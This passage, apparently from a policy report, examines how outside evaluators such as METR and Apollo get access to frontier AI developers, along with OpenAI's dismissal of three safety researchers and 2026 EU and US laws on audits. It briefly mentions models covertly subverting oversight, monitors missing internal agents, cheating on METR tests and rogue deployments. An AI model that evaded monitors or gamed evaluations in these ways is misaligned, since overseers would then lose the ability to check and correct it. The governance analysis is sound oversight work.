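SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Waiting seems reasonable, because it lets Anthropic see how well SecureBio protects secrets before sharing more of them. But it also gives SecureBio a reason not to make the current review too hostile.

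Reuters did not report which tier Faculty is in, but Anthropic said that METR has broader access and publication rights than any of its other evaluator partners. So the paid evaluator has weaker rights than the unpaid one, at least for now. If payment is a source of bias, the paid evaluator should have the stronger rights, because Accenture has more to lose from offending Anthropic and currently has less freedom to show that it hasn't held back.

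### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI took a month longer to announce its agreements, and during that time it was in a dispute over how its staff had dealt with outsiders. By October 2, it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stated reason was mishandling confidential information. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

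Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, was also involved in the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organizations. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

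OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it was discouraging contact with evaluators. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them.

Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have shared something that OpenAI's written policy prohibited but that their colleagues routinely shared as part of the job. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what information was involved and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same, and neither side has made that public.

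The dismissals may have made OpenAI's remaining staff more cautious, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, but the fear is plausible. Employees are less likely to tell METR about a problem if they think they could be fired for it.

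### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it presented them partly as a way to meet its commitments under the voluntary accord that leading AI companies had signed at the White House in September. The table gives the main terms, most of which appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

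| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could covertly subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
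| Goodfire | Analyze the internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some findings |

These terms let METR sample checkpoints, training records and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors, which is much more than the ten days of API access it had for Claude Opus 5.5. But they still let METR see much less than an employee can. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behavior METR had proposed.

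OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the best documented. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavorable, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported. Apollo's staff can talk to employees on a list OpenAI approved. If any other employee approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

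Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an evaluator is working at Halden under the same rule and an engineer mentions that the agent monitor was switched off for two weeks in March. The evaluator can publish this if the logs show the gap. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, the evaluator has to ask Halden to confirm the engineer's account. If Halden declines, the evaluator may say only that Halden declined and that this weakens the evaluator's conclusions.

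The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer's casual remark could easily be wrong. But it also means that OpenAI will hear about every informal disclosure that Apollo wants to use and can't verify on its own. An employee who tells Apollo something embarrassing about the company might reasonably expect to be identified.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the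 relationships over time.

Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. His more serious objection was that none of the four studies would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

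Some of the criticism goes too far. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Governments also have the right to approve each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets, and few people conclude that the inspections are worthless. But a single state can't replace the agency, whereas OpenAI chose its assessors and decides whether they come back.

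### The case for secrecy

The developers' strongest argument for limiting what evaluators can see and say is that evaluators often most need the information that competitors would most like to have, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on acceleration. Embedded evaluators also learn things by accident, by overhearing a conversation or glimpsing an unrelated project, and the company can't easily control this once they are in the office.

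Developers also have legal worries. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over the forensic report its security consultant had written. An evaluator's notes might end up in court in the same way. A company that volunteers for scrutiny therefore takes on a risk that a less careful rival can avoid by refusing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* answers the first worry mainly with examples from other industries. In American patent cases, lawyers for one side read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Certain senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator who accepted a similar restriction might be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be able to move there directly. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach by including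 cooling-off periods in its protocols.

Charnock and his co-authors mostly don't propose ways to protect companies from embarrassing findings. They say agreed procedures can reduce the legal risk, but a company that invites an assessment has to accept that it might look bad, because the purpose is to find out whether something is wrong. They would let a developer redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

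*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "meta-transparency", Apollo's freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the pilot. This is a good safeguard against false reassurance. It is less useful to readers who want to check an alarming conclusion, because they know the evidence exists but can't see it.

### Which terms could change a decision

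In the worked example, publishing the rushed test's warning added $3 million in lost reputation, which raised Halden's expected cost of releasing from $27.3 million to just above the $30 million cost of delay. Suppose Halden can redact the evidence but not the conclusion. If customers only half believe a warning they can't check, the loss of reputation might fall to $1.5 million. The expected cost of releasing would then be $28.8 million, less than the cost of delay, so Halden would release. A right to redact evidence can change a developer's decision even when the developer has no veto over the findings.

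Wider access could make even a private warning more persuasive, since an evaluator who can read logs, compare checkpoints and question the people who trained the model should make fewer mistakes. But evaluators keep that advantage only while they have access. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's first study six weeks, and each needs OpenAI's agreement to continue. Reuters' account of the agreement between Anthropic and METR doesn't include an end date or withdrawal terms. The charge that evaluators soften findings to keep their access applies more strongly to embedded evaluators than to ordinary testers, because embedded evaluators have more access to lose. Charnock and his co-authors want the default reversed, so that evaluators receive any relevant information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

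None of these agreements gives an evaluator authority over the developer's decisions. METR's six employees at Anthropic may learn as much as the company's own risk team, but neither they nor anyone from Apollo at OpenAI can delay a training run or a release. They can only tell the company, and in most cases the public, what they found.

The company could still commit to responding to the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that each developer make a senior employee accountable for reviewing them, send serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt. Publishing the list would take very little effort, and it would let outsiders count acknowledged changes instead of inferring them from dates.

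OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results inform OpenAI's decisions about releasing models.

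## Legal duties to admit outside evaluators

Developers can decline to renew the access that METR, Apollo and others negotiated in 2026. A law could take away that choice. But a law that mentions outside evaluators may still give them little influence, because admitting an evaluator doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings.

Disclosure duties, audit duties and stop powers are easy to confuse. A disclosure duty requires a developer to state whether outsiders tested its model. A developer under only this duty could write "no outside evaluator took part" and release the model. An audit duty requires the developer to admit an outside auditor, but the developer could still release the model. A stop power allows a regulator to restrict or halt a model based on the evidence. Only a stop power takes the release decision away from the developer, and it gives that decision to the regulator, not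 the evaluator.

The table compares the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Who must be evaluated | Who picks and pays the evaluator | Access owed | What is published | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) and its voluntary Code of Practice | Code signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Adequate access, information and time | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
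| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | None | How far outsiders were involved | Nothing specific |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027) | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | None | How the developer uses outside assessors | Nothing specific |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nobody | Whoever wants an assessment | None | A state registry of AI auditors, by 2029 | Nothing required of the developer |
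| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026, audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | Recommendations, and penalties if the developer broke the act |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill in committee) | Large developers yearly, the largest at least every six months | The developer, which must choose a licensed verifier if it is one of the largest | Materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | A written response, and possibly an emergency order |
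| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Nobody, by law | No legal rule | No legal right | No legal duty | No legal penalty |

Only one of the three powers, requiring disclosure, is in routine use. Developers name outside testers in their system cards, but several did so before any law required it. No audit under the Illinois act has begun, and no regulator is publicly known to have used a power to stop a frontier model.

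### Europe's stop power and the Code's exceptions

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models and test them against attack, but the Act lets them use their own staff. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

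An expert appointed by the Commission would have a client able to act on the findings. METR and Apollo don't have such a client when they work for a developer. The developer also couldn't end the expert's access over a report it disliked.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The Code gives 20 business days as a guide to adequate time for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5.

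A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. This exception probably won't often cover a company's most capable new model. A signatory is also excused if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter more because there are so few evaluators.

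Signatories to the Code choose their evaluators, much as they did before it. The main difference is that they must now include any available outside reports in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can read the findings.

### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. A developer that uses no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. That disclosure might embarrass a company whose rivals all name METR, but the requirement does not give METR a right of access.

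California's two newer laws regulate evaluators rather than developers. SB 813 takes effect on January 1 and creates a voluntary framework, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have demonstrated the necessary expertise, credible methods and independence. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 doesn't require any developer to obtain an evaluation. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

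Designation could still make evaluators more influential. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might require a report from a designated organization, and a later law could make such reports compulsory without having to define who is qualified. A pilot program that Connecticut enacted in May 2026 gives companies a more direct incentive to seek verification, because a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. But the program would also give companies a reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

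### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking or copying.

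The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act's definitions don't include that phrase. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might count as a financial interest, and METR's free tokens probably wouldn't, but a court could decide otherwise.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The act legally requires the developer to follow its own framework, which would otherwise be only a promise. But an auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a weak framework. The developer can also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

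The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor enforcing such a rule could have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which differed on whether AI might already have doubled the speed of the company's research. But Anthropic could have relied on the act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

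State officials might not see everything the auditor reports. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. If Anthropic had removed the evidence of acceleration from an Illinois audit, the officials responsible for enforcing the act might have known little more than the public.

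The penalties are small for companies of this size, so, like publicity, they change a decision only when the costs of releasing and delaying are already close. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Suppose Halden's framework promises to delay any release after an outside warning, and Halden gets the private warning from the rushed test. Releasing has an expected cost of $27.3 million, compared with $30 million for delay. Halden would still release if a $1 million penalty raised the cost of releasing to $28.3 million, but would delay if a $3 million penalty raised it to $30.3 million.

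### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill contains all three powers. Large developers would face an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

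Unlike the Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, not just whether the developer had followed its own rules. The bill's standard is enough risk mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the Halden example, the verifier would have to consider the $1,800 million in losses that other people would bear, which Halden leaves out. But "benefits" is a broad term, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model met the standard.

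Suppose a verifier reports on March 1 that Halden's monitoring misses half of its internal agents. The report goes to Halden and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so Halden can't ask for changes before the government sees it. Halden has until March 15 to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. By March 31, Halden must send the government its response and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

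Halden would have to answer the warning, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to fix the problem. This part of the bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a verifier, grant it access, respond or publish, but the fines don't explicitly cover inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the verifier's influence would depend heavily on those rules.

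The power to halt a model covers only emergencies. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be criminal.

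Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Most of METR's and Apollo's published findings would not meet the emergency test. Apollo didn't think the early version of Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe, and METR thought a company that looked hard enough could shut down a rogue deployment. Under the bill as introduced, METR's and Apollo's reports would probably have led to letters and opinions rather than orders.

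The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

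Another bill, from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing program inside the Department of Energy. The bill would put more pressure on release decisions, but through government testers rather than organizations like METR.

### The accord and Amodei's proposals

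On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it could be embarrassed but would not be fined.

The accord may nevertheless have had an effect sooner than the Illinois act. OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to the accord, more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due. But Altman had promised access 17 days before the accord was signed, so the agreements are at most a change that coincided with it.

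In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and govern the pace of frontier development more broadly. A legal duty to host embedded evaluators would go beyond the Illinois act, whose annual auditor may learn of a problem only months after it arises. Amodei also argued that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

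These principles seem more demanding than an earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft proposed government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies may more readily support a duty to be audited than a government power to stop them, since they can publish an audit's findings and still keep to their schedule.

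Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but doubts that they would constrain an uncooperative company. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A company has reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce, so making frameworks enforceable may weaken them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks.

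### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

Under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its auditor. The best evidence on the dangers of this arrangement comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

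The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants for two years. They left the old system in place for about half of them. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers visited some plants unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors partly according to their accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements suggested that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mainly from the worst polluters.

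The trial suggests that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit can be badly biased, even when the law requires the audit and a regulator receives the report. Banning payments that depend on what the auditor finds, as Illinois does, wouldn't remove the problem, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable report. The trial also suggests that more accurate reports can change what companies do, but the regulator could punish serious violators, so the trial doesn't show that honest reports alone would have reduced pollution.

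The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only one of these reforms might get much less of the benefit.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and get roughly the right answer, but repeating an AI test might not show which evaluator was honest. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Gujarat also had legal pollution limits, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. Finally, random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, but METR and Apollo have different specialties, and few other evaluators have comparable experience.

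Gujarat's auditors also had different motives from METR's. They were selling a routine commercial service, while METR takes no fee for evaluations, and a reputation for leniency would damage its research and fundraising. The trial is therefore better evidence about a future market of paid AI auditors than about METR today. But a legal mandate would probably create such a market, because nonprofits can't audit every large developer each year.

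The FRONTIER Act contains a partial equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. A verifier could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. That would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but they might warn about everything to protect their licenses. Developers would then learn to discount the warnings, as Halden did with a test that raised too many false alarms.

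Under the bill, very large developers could hire a licensed verifier of their choice, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The bill doesn't include random assignment or pooled pay. Kalkar and colleagues would separate payment from evaluation through a common fund, whose administrator could pay a different evaluator to re-examine disputed findings. This is closer to the Gujarat reforms and seems practical even with few evaluators, since it doesn't depend on choosing them at random.

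### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Compulsory audits may be premature while the tests are immature and few people can run them. Rushed companies and inexperienced auditors might reduce audits to checklists that satisfy the law and reassure the public without finding much. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include METR and Apollo staff, acknowledges this danger and recommends accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licensed the first one with room for a client. But waiting for mature methods also has drawbacks, because developers will keep releasing models in the meantime and auditors learn partly by doing audits.

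The regulator may not be ready either. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for giving little substance to the office that would run the system. That office would have to write licensing rules within 180 days, judge the verifiers' methods and monitor their work. Without qualified staff, its licenses would give little assurance that a verifier was competent. This is a good argument for funding the office, but it doesn't show that companies should be free to refuse outside evaluators.

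Industry critics also worry about cost and secrecy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in an earlier draft of the federal proposal. Both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act allow on-site review and confidentiality rules, which reduce the risk of leaks. They also exempt smaller companies from audits, so the cost would fall on developers that can afford it. A duty that covered every large developer could even help the careful ones, since their rivals could no longer avoid the burden of admitting evaluators.

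A government could misuse a power to stop models, for example by threatening a company that had offended it. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by setting time limits on orders, requiring a written finding for a final order and allowing appeals in court. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. These protections would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model on uncertain evidence, and the Secretary could decline to act on a verifier's warning. If officials were reluctant to use the power, evaluators would gain less influence from it.

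Kalkar and her co-authors object that the new laws focus too narrowly on catastrophic risks at a few frontier companies. A hospital or employer needs to know how a system performs in its own setting, and an audit of OpenAI's biosecurity won't show whether a hiring tool is unfair. This is a good reason to add other kinds of evaluation, but the case for compulsory audits of catastrophic risk is still strong because the developer bears so little of the possible loss.

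Even people who favor compulsory evaluation disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. One set of rules would be easier for companies to follow than several. But if Congress passed a weak law that overrode the states, Illinois could lose its audit duty before the first audit. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill is meant to displace. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.
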